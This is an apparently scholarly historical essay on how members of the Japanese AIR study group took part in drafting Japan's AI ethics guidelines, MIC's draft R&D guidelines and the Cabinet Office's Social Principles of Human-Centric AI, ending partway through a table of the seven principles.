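# The AIR Study Group's Role in Japanese Government AI Policy Discussions

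## AIR's origins and how Japan's ministries consult experts

Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility (AIR) is a Japanese study group in which computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists work together to study how artificial intelligence affects society. Arisa Ema, a researcher in science and technology studies (STS, the social study of how people make and use science and technology), and Hiromitsu Hattori, a computer scientist at Ritsumeikan University, founded it with colleagues in 2014. AIR is not a government body, but it has a place in the history of AI policy because some of its members joined the panels that wrote Japan's first AI principles. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) convened one such panel, the Conference toward AI Network Society, in October 2016. The Cabinet Office set up another in 2018, which drafted the Social Principles of Human-Centric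 AI.

A seat on a panel is limited evidence of influence, because a scholar may sit in a personal capacity while her study group submits nothing, and the panel's published text may contain little from any one member. Tracing AIR's part in policy therefore means asking who held a seat, what the group itself submitted to the government, and whether the wording of a finished text can be linked to either.

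### The journal cover and the ethics committee

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the country's main learned society for AI researchers, redesigned its journal's cover at the start of 2014, after decades of dense text and diagrams. The new cover showed a young woman holding a broom, with a thick cable plugged into her back. The society had apologised for it by 10 January, according to Phys.org's *Japan academics sorry for 'robot' cleaning woman cover* (2014). The anthropologist James Wright writes in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023) that the drawing had won a competition among JSAI members. Critics on social media objected that the picture tied women to housework, and that the judges, from a society run overwhelmingly by men, had apparently seen no problem with it.

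JSAI's journal ran a special section on the dispute in March 2014. It included Ikeda and Yamasaki's (2014) *Analyses on Opinions and Arguments of the Cover Design*, which analyzes the cover using visual representation studies. Meanwhile, Ema, a JSAI member, lobbied the society to set up an ethics committee, and Wright credits her with succeeding. In APF Canada's 2020 interview *Advancing AI Ethics in Japan*, Ema more modestly says that the committee was set up after the controversy, and that the same incident prompted her and her colleagues to establish AIR.

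The committee first met on 15 December 2014, according to JSAI's list of meetings. Ema, in *Arisa EMA / 江間 有沙*, her personal website, dates her own membership from 2015 to 2022, so she seems to have pressed for a committee that began without her. By June 2016 she and Hattori were two of its nine members, as JSAI's *人工知能学会倫理委員会とは* (2016), a set of slides introducing the committee, records. The others were four AI researchers, a science writer, a business consultant and the novelist Satoshi Hase. (Wright names a different novelist, Taiyo Fujii.)

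In those slides, the members described a very different worry from the one that had led to the committee's creation. AI was booming, it had no agreed definition, and someone outside the field might hastily issue "three laws of AI" at any moment. The members wanted to speak first and to keep the subject from becoming a political or marketing tool.

### JSAI's guidelines of 2017

The committee responded with a draft code of conduct for researchers, which it presented at JSAI's annual meeting on 6 June 2016 and posted online the next day. The society's board approved a revised version on 28 February 2017, according to JSAI's page on the guidelines' history, *「人工知能学会 倫理指針」について* (2017).

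The first eight clauses of *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017) require the society's members to serve humanity, obey the law, respect privacy, be fair, keep AI safe and under control, act with integrity, check the effects of what they build, and keep listening to the public. The accountability clause also obliges them to warn society of any danger they identify, and it protects people who report misuse.

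Clause 9 is unusual because it requires AI itself to follow the same rules as the members "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society". In *The Ethics Committee, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI)*, the committee's chair, Matsuo (2017), compared it with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He thought the idea would come easily to a public raised on the cartoon robots Astro Boy and Doraemon, and he pointed to the European Union's debate over legal personhood for robots. He did not explain how a machine would comply. The clause was meant to make people ask what compliance, or membership of society, could mean for an AI system.

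The other eight clauses also had no means of enforcement. Matsuo wrote that the guidelines were "not intended to come into practice immediately" and that the society had no immediate plan to check papers or projects against them. He hoped the guidelines would start a conversation with the public, and quoted with approval a panelist's remark that people first needed to know that researchers "are not mad scientists".

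Wright objects that a scandal over sexism led to a document that doesn't mention sexism. He argues that JSAI recast a complaint about its members' attitudes as a problem of public misunderstanding. The text supports his main point. Under Clause 4, members should acknowledge that the use of AI may add to inequality and discrimination, and avoid bias when they develop it, but this concerns the products of research. The cover was the society's own conduct, which the guidelines address only through a general promise to be fair. JSAI did want dialogue, however. In May 2017, three months after the guidelines came out, it held an open discussion where slightly more than half of those attending were from the general public.

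### Who belonged to AIR and what they did

The best evidence of the group's membership is its joint work. Twelve researchers co-wrote an early questionnaire survey, *Automated driving, nursing, disaster prevention* (Ema, Akiya et al., 2016). Eleven of them were also investigators on a larger project, which the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public funder, supported from November 2016 to March 2020. The project's English title, as given in JST's *Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility*, included the group's name, and JST listed AIR as a cooperating organisation.

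Ema's (江間) annual report on the project for fiscal 2018, *多様な価値への気づきを支援するシステムとその研究体制の構築* (roughly, "building a system to support awareness of diverse values, and a research structure for it"), lists seventeen people and their posts. Several worked in computing or engineering, including Hattori and a doctoral student, Mamoru Yoshizoe, at Ritsumeikan, Hirotaka Osawa at Tsukuba, Ryutaro Ichise at the National Institute of Informatics and Kazunori Komatani at Osaka. Others came from the humanities and social sciences, including Akinori Kubo at Hitotsubashi, Mikihito Tanaka at Waseda, Reina Saijo at Hokkaido and Nobutsugu Kanzaki at Nanzan, who coordinated the scholarly work on the concept of value. Yoshimi Yashiro held a post at Kyoto University's stem cell institute.

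The philosopher Minao Kukita, of Nagoya University's graduate school of information science, is also on the list. Whether he belonged to AIR affects how much of the later policy record counts as the group's. The evidence is indirect, but it is reasonable to count him as a member because he took part in the group's shared work for at least three years. He signed the 2016 survey and co-wrote, with Ema, Hattori and eight others, a case study on a 2017 dispute over a research paper about fan fiction. In December 2018 he helped to run a workshop on military uses of AI, where the team tried out its own software. However, when Ema's report identifies individual speakers as being from AIR, it names only Osawa and Kojiro Honda, of Kanazawa Medical University.

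The 2016 survey illustrates how the group worked. In December 2015, Ema and colleagues asked AI researchers, social scientists, humanities scholars, policy makers, science fiction writers and the public about future relations between people and machines. Two months later, they surveyed AI researchers in industry, journalists, and specialists in fields such as law and religion. Respondents were comparatively willing to use AI in driving, disaster prevention and military activities, where society has to decide together. For decisions about their own lives, they tended to want humans to lead, with AI as a tool. The survey was meant to identify such differences before anyone built or bought the systems.

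The JST project started from the idea that people with different values have little contact, and that when they do meet, the result is often an online flame war, much as happened to JSAI in 2014. Ema's report describes visits to workplaces that were bringing in AI and robots, including dairy farms and a care home, and oral histories with people who had lived through the AI boom of the 1980s and 1990s. Novelists and playwrights wrote fiction based on interviews with computing researchers. Hattori's team built software to display the range of opinion in a live discussion. They tried it in 2017 at an event for about seventy people, found that typing in every remark was impractical, and added speech input. Ema and her colleagues also held workshops to send Japanese cases and comments to the IEEE, the international engineers' association, on its draft *Ethically Aligned Design*.

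JST's *研究開発プロジェクト事後評価報告書* (2020), the funder's evaluation after the project closed, credits the project with a network that included JSAI, the research institute RIKEN, start-ups and government ministries. The evaluators thought the project might be the reason AI researchers had begun to think actively about the social effects of their work, but criticized it for not making clear where it stood in relation to earlier research. The evaluation is generous, and JST was judging its own grant. It shows that the project had contact with government, but not that it contributed to any government text.

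### The report for the National Diet Library

AIR did one piece of work for the state as a group. In fiscal 2017 the National Diet Library, whose research bureau serves Japan's parliament, commissioned a study of AI and employment. AIR members led the case studies, according to Ema's report. The bureau edited and published the result in March 2018, and that July AIR posted an English translation on its website with added notes for foreign readers.

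The summary of the National Diet Library's *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence/Robotics and Work/Employment* (2018) is cautious about the AI boom. The researchers studied sectors already using AI and robots, such as healthcare, elderly care, education, hospitality, transport and farming. They concluded that, in the short term, machines were taking over tasks rather than whole jobs, and that many problems blamed on AI came from older information technology. They warned that the pursuit of efficiency could steer and restrict what workers and consumers do, and they called for training in the ethical and social aspects of AI as well as the technical ones.

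Guidelines for AI developers were under discussion at the time. The report, from a study that AIR's members carried out for a state institution, urges a wider view of AI policy that includes nurses, farmers and other practitioners who reorganise their own work around the technology.

The library's summary of the study does not name AIR. The study is attributed to AIR in Ema's project report, in her 2020 interview, where she calls it a technology assessment, and by Wright, and there is no reason to doubt them. The study is the clearest case of AIR advising a state body as a group. But the library supplies research to legislators and does not draft principles. The ministries that draft them consult experts in another way.

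### How an expert panel works

A Japanese ministry that wants outside advice usually convenes a panel and chooses its members individually. The published roster gives each person's name and post. In a typical example, *ＡＩ利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 構成員等名簿* lists the members of a Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) study group on civil liability in the use of AI. A law professor chairs the group. Its nine members include Ema and Matsuo, and other government offices, the bar federation and the insurers' association attend as observers.

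Some members of these panels clearly represent a constituency. The roster of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) panel, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員*, includes a vice-chair of the business federation Keidanren and the secretary-general of a national housewives' association. METI and the Cabinet Office's *「人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議」議長、副議長及び構成員について* (2023) both list Ema as an associate professor at the University of Tokyo, and neither entry mentions AIR. Officially, the ministries were consulting a university researcher, and the rosters would not show anything AIR contributed through her.

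Officials of the convening ministry usually act as the secretariat. They arrange the agenda, circulate papers and prepare drafts, which the members then discuss and amend. Members can also help with the drafting, as one panel member whom Wright interviewed did for the principles. Wright also notes that the same experts appear on successive AI panels, which he takes as a sign of how few people in Japan worked on these questions. When two panels publish similar texts, the similarity may come from shared members, shared officials or foreign documents that both panels consulted. Published minutes help to distinguish these sources because they record what the panel discussed.

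Much of the discussion falls under ELSI, short for ethical, legal and social implications. The term comes from a programme attached to the Human Genome Project in the United States in 1990, and it entered Japanese government policy documents in 2004. Under this approach, scientists develop a technology while other specialists identify the problems it may cause, so that society can deal with them and enjoy the benefits. JSAI's ethics committee took this approach and put the acronym in its web address.

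Koichi Mikami, Ema, Jusaku Minari and Go Yoshizawa criticised the approach in 2021. As Wright summarises them, ELSI in Japan puts ethics downstream of research and leaves ethicists subordinate to engineers. Ema, AIR's co-founder, was therefore a critic of the framework within which the government was asking for her advice. She and Yoshizawa had been investigators on AIR's values project. The group's survey had used the language of "responsible research and innovation", a rival approach that involves the public and other stakeholders "from the early stages", as Ema and colleagues put it in *Future Relations between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*.

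The panels produced soft law, meaning agreed guidance that has no legal force. MIC's panel described its 2017 draft guidelines for AI developers in those terms and ruled out treating them as a step towards regulation. Soft law needs no vote in the Diet. Members and officials settle the wording in the panel's own meetings, so the minutes are the first place to look for the effect of any one member.

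## The communications ministry's conference and its draft guidelines, 2016 to 2017

MIC regulates telecommunications, and its work on AI grew out of that role. It set up a study group on increasingly "intelligent" information technology in February 2015 and a successor a year later, under Osamu Sudoh, an information studies professor at the University of Tokyo. According to the officials' briefing for the MIC Conference's first meeting, the second group looked ahead to the 2040s. Its task was to describe the society Japan should aim for as AI systems became linked over networks, and to make a first assessment of the effects and risks.

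The group's interim report of 15 April 2016 included eight principles for AI developers as a basis for discussion. Two weeks later, the minister, Sanae Takaichi, took them to a meeting of G7 information ministers in Takamatsu. The one-page handout, MIC's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, cited the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security as a precedent. Takaichi proposed that the G7 countries lead international discussions towards a similar non-binding framework for AI. The other governments agreed to a discussion, as the MIC official Yukiko Tsuchiya recounts in *Towards AI Network Society* (2018), but they did not agree to the eight principles.

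In May and June 2016 the cabinet wrote the task into two national plans, both of which listed transparency and controllability as topics. The MIC Conference first met on 31 October. By then MIC had a list of principles, a non-binding format and an international audience in mind, so the new members were revising an existing proposal.

### Ema and Kukita on the committees

The MIC Conference had a main body and two working committees. One committee drafted the development guidelines, and the other assessed the impact and risks of AI networks. Under the development committee's rules, meetings were normally open and the papers went online.

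The main conference had thirty members in October 2016 and thirty-four by July 2017, not counting four advisers. The members were mostly senior professors and the heads of companies such as NEC, Fujitsu and NTT Data. Ema and Kukita were not members of the main conference, but both sat on its development and impact committees, which had thirty-eight and thirty-four members respectively by July 2017. Hattori, AIR's other founder, was on neither committee.

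MIC listed Ema as a project lecturer at the University of Tokyo and Kukita as an associate professor at Nagoya University, without mentioning AIR. The same lists identify Noriko Kondo as secretary-general of a study group on technology for older people and Keisuke Katsuki as secretary-general of an internet users' association. MIC was evidently willing to list small civil groups as affiliations, which makes it more likely that Ema and Kukita were there as individual academics rather than as representatives of AIR.

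Similar ideas could also have reached MIC through JSAI's ethics committee. Matsuo, who chaired that committee, is listed as a member of both the main conference and the development committee. In *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, Wright says that the MIC Conference drew on the JSAI committee to help set its agenda.

Ema attended the development committee on 8 November and 13 December 2016, and the impact committee on 10 November, 23 January and 20 February 2017. Kukita attended the impact committee on 10 November and 30 May. Neither attended the development committee on 16 February, and Kukita also missed its two earlier meetings. His attendance shows that he took part, but not that he contributed any of the wording.

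The minutes of 8 November 2016 contain no remarks by Ema, but those of 20 February 2017 summarise three. She asked for the scenarios of AI use to indicate what period they described. After Kondo proposed elder care, she asked for childcare to be added too, and for lifelong learning to be considered alongside the education of schoolchildren. Her longest comment was about risk communication. She said the term was now understood to include using citizens' opinions and the knowledge of people on the ground to work out which technologies to introduce and what their risks were.

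That last remark is close to AIR's own method, since the group had been surveying the public and visiting farms and care homes. Its effect is harder to find. The MIC Conference's *報告書2017（案）* (2017), a summary of its draft report issued that June, mentions neither risk communication nor childcare. It lists "education and learning" as a field of use, but that heading was already under discussion on 20 February, and another member, the lawyer Kensaku Fukui, also spoke about lifelong learning that day.

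Other members' remarks from the same meeting are easier to match to the June summary. Yoichiro Itakura, a lawyer, raised the problem of dealings between people who use AI and those who do not or cannot, and the summary lists almost the same problem among its points for attention. The summary is only a few slides long, so Ema's suggestions may have gone into the longer scenarios. But her recorded comments concerned the impact assessment, and the other committee was responsible for the principles.

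### The nine principles

MIC published the *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017) on 28 July 2017, together with the "Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions". The table compares the Takamatsu handout with the 2017 principles, using Tsuchiya's English wording and the explanations in the June summary.

| Principle | What developers should do: April 2016 | What developers should do: 2017 |
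|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | (not included) | Pay attention to whether systems can connect and work together: follow international standards, open up interfaces, license essential patents fairly |
| Transparency | Ensure that the system's behaviour can be explained and verified | Pay attention to whether people can check inputs and outputs and explain the results, within reason |
| Controllability | Ensure that humans can control the system | Pay attention to controllability, and try to test it in advance |
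| Safety | Take care that the system does not endanger life or body | Take the same care, and extend it to property; explain the design of systems that make safety decisions |
| Security | Ensure that the system is robust and dependable | Pay attention to security, and build in protection during development |
| Privacy | Take care that the system does not infringe privacy | Take the same care, and try to assess the privacy risks in advance |
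| Ethics | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy | Do the same; try to prevent unfair discrimination arising from biased training data; heed international human rights and humanitarian law |
| User assistance | Take care that the system helps users and gives them choices | Take the same care, with timely information, usable interfaces and attention to vulnerable people |
| Accountability | Achieve accountability to users and others | Make efforts towards it: explain the technology, and listen to those affected |

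In its slides of January 2017, MIC put the new principle, collaboration, first, and proposed it to emphasise the benefits of linking AI systems. MIC grouped most of the other principles by type of risk: transparency and controllability for risks peculiar to AI, security and safety for engineering risks, and privacy and ethics for legal and social risks. None of the principles was addressed to AI itself, as JSAI's Clause 9 was.

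Five "basic philosophies" precede the principles. The first is a human-centred society in which everyone shares the benefits of AI networks and people keep their dignity and autonomy. The second is that countries and other stakeholders should share the guidelines, and examples of good practice, as non-binding soft law. The third is a proper balance between benefits and risks, with respect for open research, fair competition and freedom of expression. The fourth is that the guidelines should not favour any particular technology or burden developers excessively. The fifth is that the guidelines should be continually reviewed and revised.

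The introduction rules out regulation because AI was still developing, and the English version Wright quotes puts the word "NOT" in capitals. In the Japanese text, MIC adds that AI services cross borders, so the guidance needed international agreement. Participants in a March 2017 symposium held by the MIC Conference, with speakers from Japan, the United States and Europe, had also leaned towards soft law.

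MIC had nevertheless considered giving the principles some force. In the January slides, officials asked whether the government should base purchasing conditions for AI on the principles, whether an independent body should offer voluntary certification of AI systems, and whether the law should reduce a user's liability when a compliant system caused an accident. Each measure would have given developers a commercial reason to comply without a new prohibition. The June summary includes none of them in its principles or in the roles it sets out for governments and developers. It leaves insurance for users and the division of responsibility after an accident for later study.

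### How the committee settled controllability

At the development committee's first meeting, Koichi Takahashi, a researcher at the RIKEN institute, spoke about transparency and controllability. Satoshi Kurihara, who headed an AI research centre at the University of Electro-Communications, also spoke about controllability. A panel member who helped draft the principles later told Wright that controllability had been a difficult subject. The group's computer scientists expected future AI to escape human control, but its legal scholars insisted that people had to stay in control.

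These positions do not strictly contradict each other, because the computer scientists were making a prediction while the lawyers were stating what a legal system needs. At the first meeting, Takehiro Ohya, a law professor at Keio University, said that AI should not have to solve moral dilemmas that people cannot solve themselves, but that someone must bear responsibility for the harm after an accident. He returned to the issue of responsibility in February, when he warned of a "liability gap". If no one can control a system, it becomes much harder to say whose fault the harm was.

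The drafter told Wright that the group "tried to take an abstract and soft law approach" so that both sides could agree. Under the abstract wording of 2017, developers should "pay attention to" controllability. According to the explanation in the June summary, they should try to verify it beforehand and, as far as the technology allows, consider whether humans or "other trustworthy AI" can supervise the system effectively and step in. A computer scientist who expected control to fail could accept this because a technology might allow very little, and a lawyer could accept it because controllability was still a principle and developers were expected to test for it. The drawback was that neither the principle nor its explanation covered what to do with a system that fails the test. The wording had also changed from control "by humans", the phrase in the Takamatsu handout, to control by humans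 or another machine.

The dispute probably does not explain all of the softening. "Ensure" also became "pay attention to" in the principles on transparency and security, and accountability became something to make efforts towards. Wright's interviewee described no comparable split over those principles. The general preference for soft law and the worry about burdening developers are more likely explanations for these changes.

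The conference postponed the question of how to control AI systems that interact with one another. At the main conference's meeting on 27 April 2017, Hiroshi Nakagawa, a computer scientist at the University of Tokyo, pointed out that several AI systems, such as connected self-driving cars, might interact in unexpected ways and cause harm. Koichi Hori, the development committee's technical adviser, was unsure whether this was a matter for developers or for the companies running services, and suggested that the answer depended on the planned guidelines for AI use. The June summary lists technology for monitoring, stopping, disconnecting or repairing other AI systems as a subject for future research. This is an odd gap in guidelines about AI networks, since the danger Nakagawa described comes from connecting AI systems.

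### Industry's objections

MIC took public comments on the outstanding issues until 31 January 2017. The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a business association, sent its views that day. It argued that innovation needed a free and open environment, and that MIC should clarify how AI differed from existing computer systems, even without an agreed definition of AI. JANE thought privacy was better dealt with when people used a system than when engineers developed it. It warned that certification and pressure to provide information could discourage developers. It also wanted MIC to consider whether society would accept AI and whether AI would widen economic and social disparities.

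The 2017 text partly meets these objections. Its principles do not include certification, and under a note to the transparency principle, developers are not expected to disclose algorithms, source code or training data. The MIC Conference kept its position on privacy, that developers should assess the risks in advance and build in protection. It listed public acceptance and inequality as future tasks.

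Some of the argument took place inside the MIC Conference, where large companies had seats. At the April meeting, NEC's chairman, Nobuhiro Endo, asked what standard would decide whether the balance of benefits and risks was "appropriate", and who might impose the "excessive burden" that the draft warned against. Susumu Hirano, the law and policy scholar who chaired the development committee, answered that both phrases were deliberately open. He said that international society would judge the right balance as times changed, and that the burden could come from that society, from individual countries or from others concerned. Hori answered more narrowly that the guidelines themselves should not become the burden. Endo wanted a firmer criterion than Hirano offered, with the text making a human-centred society the test of a proper balance.

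Two small changes in the June text can be traced to that meeting. Endo objected that the draft limited developers' duties to what was reasonable for the technology, and asked that the intended use count as well. Hori agreed, noting that a program for playing Go differs from one that diagnoses patients. In the June text, the explanation of the transparency principle refers to both the technology and its use. Takahashi observed that the note on disclosure covered algorithms and source code but not training data, which might also be a trade secret. By June the note covered training data too. Others may have made the same requests elsewhere, but each change matches a specific request that a named person had made within the previous two months. None of Ema's recorded remarks can be traced into the principles in this way.

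Preferred Networks, a Tokyo machine-learning company, left the panel altogether. Its president, Toru Nishikawa, was on the main conference in October 2016 and still listed on 20 January 2017, but had gone by June. Its chief strategy officer, Hiroshi Maruyama, sat on both committees. In February 2017 officials told each committee that he had asked to resign, and the minutes give no reason. (When the head of Microsoft Japan left the main conference that April, the minutes explained that he had changed jobs within the company.)

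Maruyama's resignation seems likely to have involved a disagreement over substance. At the first development meeting, he had argued that development and operation cannot be separated in machine learning, so one set of guidelines should cover both. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, and its operators may continue training it after release. The MIC Conference kept to its plan of writing guidelines for developers first and for users later. In an opinion for the Cabinet Office council in May 2018, Preferred Networks (2018) complained that people were using "AI" for several different things. The company wrote that applying an argument about one kind to another could sacrifice benefits or lead people to overlook real risks. It also wanted experts who understood statistical machine learning to lead any debate about that technology. The opinion is consistent with Maruyama's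 earlier complaint, but it came more than a year after he resigned and does not establish why he did.

Some of those who stayed also objected to the definition of AI. In April 2017 Toyoaki Nishida, an AI researcher at Kyoto University, criticised the draft for defining AI software as programs that learn. He said that learning was only one way to build such systems, and that the harder questions came from machines that made decisions in place of people, such as whether to continue life support. He wanted the definition to include autonomy.

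### Why MIC wrote of "AI networks"

MIC preferred the term "AI network" to "AI", and defined it as a system that includes AI connected to the internet or another communications network. One of Wright's interviewees, a member of the MIC Conference, thought the idea inherently Japanese because it treats humans and AI as interdependent and does not divide subject from object as "Western" thought does. Another attributed the choice of term to a "political struggle between three ministries" over which of them should own AI. By this account, AI belonged to METI if it was an industry, to the education and science ministry if it was a technology, and to MIC if it was a network.

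The guidelines give some support to the first explanation, since their ideal is for people to live "in harmony with AI networks". But the second fits more of the evidence. MIC's 2016 study group was originally named for the impact of intelligent information and communications technology, and adopted the phrase "AI networking" in time for its interim report that April. The principle that MIC added after Takamatsu, and placed first, deals with interconnection, protocols, standards and patent licences, which are the ordinary business of a telecommunications ministry. The three ministries were officially cooperating on AI research at the time, and the other two sent observers to the MIC Conference, but MIC could still have marked out its own part of the field. Both explanations could also be true, since a scholar on the panel could find a philosophy in a phrase that officials had chosen for administrative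 reasons.

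## The Cabinet Office and the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, 2016 to 2019

The Cabinet Office convened an Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society in May 2016, within weeks of Takaichi's proposal at Takamatsu. Yuko Harayama, who sat on the government's science and technology council, chaired it, and Ema was a member. The board met six times and finished in January 2017.

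Sixteen months later, on 8 May 2018, an official summarised the board's report at the first meeting of a new Cabinet Office council, according to the minutes (内閣府, *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録*, 2018). The report had six headings: ethics, law, the economy, education, society, and research and development. Under ethics, the board warned that AI might steer people's feelings, beliefs or behaviour without their knowledge, or rank and select people. The legal questions included who is responsible after an accident and who owns what an AI system creates. Under society, the board listed discrimination and a divide between those who can use AI and those who cannot. The board offered these as issues for ministries and the OECD to consider, and the new council was given the job of turning them into principles.

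### The council and its three sources

Sudoh, who chaired the MIC Conference, also chaired the council. The vice-chair was Hiroaki Kitano, head of Sony's computer science laboratory and leader of a task force on AI principles at the business federation Keidanren. Hirano, Hori, Nakagawa, Ohya, Kondo and Matsuo had also served on MIC's panels, and Maruyama of Preferred Networks had served on them until he resigned.

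Under its rules, the council was to draw on three existing or planned texts: MIC's draft development guidelines, JSAI's ethical guidelines and Keidanren's principles. People from AIR had sat on the committees that produced the first two, so the group's ideas could have reached the council through those documents as well as through Ema, who was a member.

That route proved limited. When Matsuo presented the JSAI guidelines in May, he described them as perfectly ordinary commitments to human welfare and responsible conduct. He then said that ethics would count for little unless Japan won in industry, and that the country might already have lost. Kitano agreed, comparing Japan to a football team losing 5–0 away from home. Hori objected that the council was writing for an international audience and did not much need to discuss who was winning.

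The Social Principles contain no equivalent of the most distinctive part of the JSAI guidelines, the clause addressed to AI itself. The council came closest in November, when Nakagawa suggested giving AI some kind of rights, an idea he credited to discussions in the European Union. Ohya replied that the law could make an AI system a legal person, but that this would achieve little unless the system also had property to pay for any harm it caused. The draft that followed left responsibility with the people and organisations involved.

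Keidanren's influence is much easier to see. In May, Kitano described its goal as an "AI-Ready Japan", with companies and society reorganised so that AI would be useful. By October, "AI-Ready Society" was the central idea of the council's outline. The idea came to have five parts: people who understand AI's strengths and biases, social systems that can adapt to it, open and competitive industry, research that keeps producing new ideas, and governance that keeps up. In December, Kondo complained that the phrase was hard to understand and that she could not find it in foreign documents. The officials kept it and promised to explain it.

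By Ema's count, women made up 13.8 percent of the council, equivalent to four members out of twenty-nine. The figure for the MIC Conference was about 5 percent. Hori raised the matter in October 2018, after speaking at a UNESCO round table where about half the panel and half the audience were women. According to the minutes, he said the council had too many men by world standards.

### How "diversity and inclusion" became a value

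The outline that officials presented on 2 October had five elements: diversity, productivity, creativity, sustainability and safety. It also had seven principles, and the second was "diversity, inclusion". Under this principle, people of every background, nationality and way of life should be able to benefit from AI, and nobody should use it in ways that sort or divide people.

Kitano wanted the elements ranked. He said Keidanren's members had concluded that diversity and sustainability mattered most, since creativity came from diversity and no society could last without safety. The lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka asked for human dignity to be added, noting that it appears in the preamble to the United Nations Charter. Hirano thought the outline should explicitly oppose unjust discrimination.

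By the next meeting, on 6 November, officials had reduced the five elements to three values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Diversity and inclusion no longer had its own principle. Takao Nitta, who was in charge of the secretariat, explained that dignity concerned the individual, diversity and inclusion concerned individuals living together, and sustainability added the dimension of time.

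Two members then asked for changes to the new passage, according to the November minutes. Kazuto Ataka, chief strategy officer of Yahoo Japan, wanted it to mention creating value out of diversity. Maruyama pointed out that "inclusion" was in the heading but not in the paragraph underneath. The draft of 13 December met both requests by describing a society that flexibly includes people with different backgrounds and values, and creates new value as a result. The government kept this wording in the final text of March 2019.

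Keidanren and the officials were therefore mainly responsible for including the phrase, and two company representatives helped word it. Treating it as a value instead of a principle meant that it described an ideal and no longer told people what to do. The October rule against using AI to sort or divide people is missing from the officials' account of the later drafts, but part of it survived in the fairness principle, which rules out unjust discrimination, as Hirano had asked.

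### Ema's requests and the text that followed

Ema's interest in diversity was different. At the October meeting she said that a society with many different values is bound to have conflicts, dilemmas and trade-offs, so people need ways to talk them through. The outline didn't mention dialogue. She said she had made the same point at the previous meeting, on 5 September, and the attendance list for that meeting includes her.

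Sudoh agreed that dialogue was important, and Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the internet company Dwango, took up her point about conflict. In November an NEC representative who worked on technical standards said the transparency principle was now largely about dialogue in society. By December the draft required open dialogue about how people use, adopt and operate AI, and the final text kept that requirement.

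This is better evidence of influence than anything in the records of the MIC Conference. Ema made a specific request twice, the chair supported it, and the next draft reflected it. The evidence is not conclusive, because Kitano had also spoken about communicating with the public, and the officials were following similar work at the OECD and in Europe. The request fitted AIR's values project, but no one mentioned the group.

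A smaller change, to the conclusion, can be traced to Ema with more confidence. The October outline ended with a list of international meetings at which Japan would publicise the principles. Ema called this flat (*ajikenai*) and said Japan should first put its own house in order. When Nitta presented the new ending in November, he repeated the word and said he was responding to her comment. The revised conclusion called on the Japanese government and other organisations to share the principles, and provided for later revision.

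Her main criticism, that the parts of the outline did not connect, had less effect. The outline described a changed industrial structure, for example, but none of the seven principles covered how to achieve this, and employment was barely mentioned any more. Nitta admitted the fault and blamed a lack of time. In November, an insurance executive, Shinichi Urakawa, was still asking how the three values led to the AI-Ready Society and the principles.

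Ema attended the November meeting, but the minutes record no remark by her. She was absent in December, but her name came up repeatedly. The December minutes show that she and Hori had drafted the passage on governance. In their draft, society would keep updating its goals for AI, listen to people who struggle to make themselves heard, and have a system for tackling the latest social and technical problems.

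Maruyama noticed that the reference to "agile" governance he had requested in November was missing. Hori explained that he had written about acting quickly and across ministries, but Ema had changed this to "always at the cutting edge" because ordinary readers would find it clearer. She had also proposed cutting the passage heavily to match the others. Sudoh and Kitano wanted it longer, and Hori offered to send a fuller version.

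Hori and Nakagawa also credited Ema with smaller comments. She and Hori had worried that a sentence about the society to be achieved "by using AI" sounded arrogant, as if AI had to come first. She had told Nakagawa that a sentence on people's abilities was repetitive. These comments were editorial, but they show that Ema worked on the text between meetings, which the minutes would not normally record. She also co-wrote one passage, so she contributed more to the Social Principles than her recorded remarks suggest. The minutes contain no indication that she consulted AIR about the text.

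### The proposal on military AI

At the first meeting, Ataka proposed that the principles generally prohibit the use of AI in weapons, on land, at sea, in the air and in cyberspace. Six months later he argued against including such a rule, saying that other countries would do as they liked in secret and Japan would only restrict itself.

He was responding to Kondo, who had asked in November whether the passage on sustainability could include a message about a peaceful society without war. Sudoh replied that China and France were openly planning military uses of AI. Kondo said that this was how men thought, and that a new technology ought to open up other possibilities.

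Nakagawa suggested a possible middle position, saying that the IEEE had found agreement on one point in its work on *Ethically Aligned Design*, that nobody should build weapons humans cannot control. Kitano answered that some people defended AI weapons as more accurate and so less dangerous to civilians, an argument he thought very hard to rebut. He preferred to leave the matter to disarmament talks. Sudoh wanted principles that all the G20 countries could accept, and declared the question pending.

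The council did not return to it on 13 December, and the officials' summary of that day's draft contains no rule on military use. An unnamed member later said that the council had dropped a proposed ban. The minutes fit that account and suggest that the council dropped the ban because the chair and vice-chair feared it would lose them international agreement.

### The seven principles

Kitano had suggested in October that the council separate principles for society, especially lawmakers and government, from principles for developers. Most published AI principles were for developers, he said, and Japan could contribute something new by addressing the state. Members liked the idea. In November Hirano proposed that the council refer to MIC's work for the developer principles, since MIC's panel had spent a year or two on them and the council had only weeks, and Kitano agreed. The council told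 developers to adopt their own principles, gave some examples, and concentrated on principles for society.

This decision further reduced AIR's indirect influence. The council used MIC's draft guidelines as a reference and wrote its seven social principles largely from scratch. The table gives their content in the December draft.

| Principle | What the December 2018 draft required |
|---|---|
| Human-centric | AI must not infringe basic human rights. It should extend people's abilities as well as replace labour, and people should decide how to use it. |
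| Education and literacy | Everyone, from small children to older people, should be able to learn about AI and data. Developers should understand how society uses their products. |
| Privacy | Nobody should suffer because others share or use personal data against that person's wishes. This applies to governments too. |
| Security | Society should weigh the safety that automation brings against attacks and rare failures, and avoid depending on a few AI systems. |
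| Fair competition | No country or company should use a dominant position in AI to collect data unfairly, infringe sovereignty or compete unfairly. |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | AI should not cause unjust discrimination. People should receive suitable explanations and have a chance for open dialogue. |
| Innovation | Research should be international and diverse, people and data should move freely, and governments should reform rules that get in the way. |

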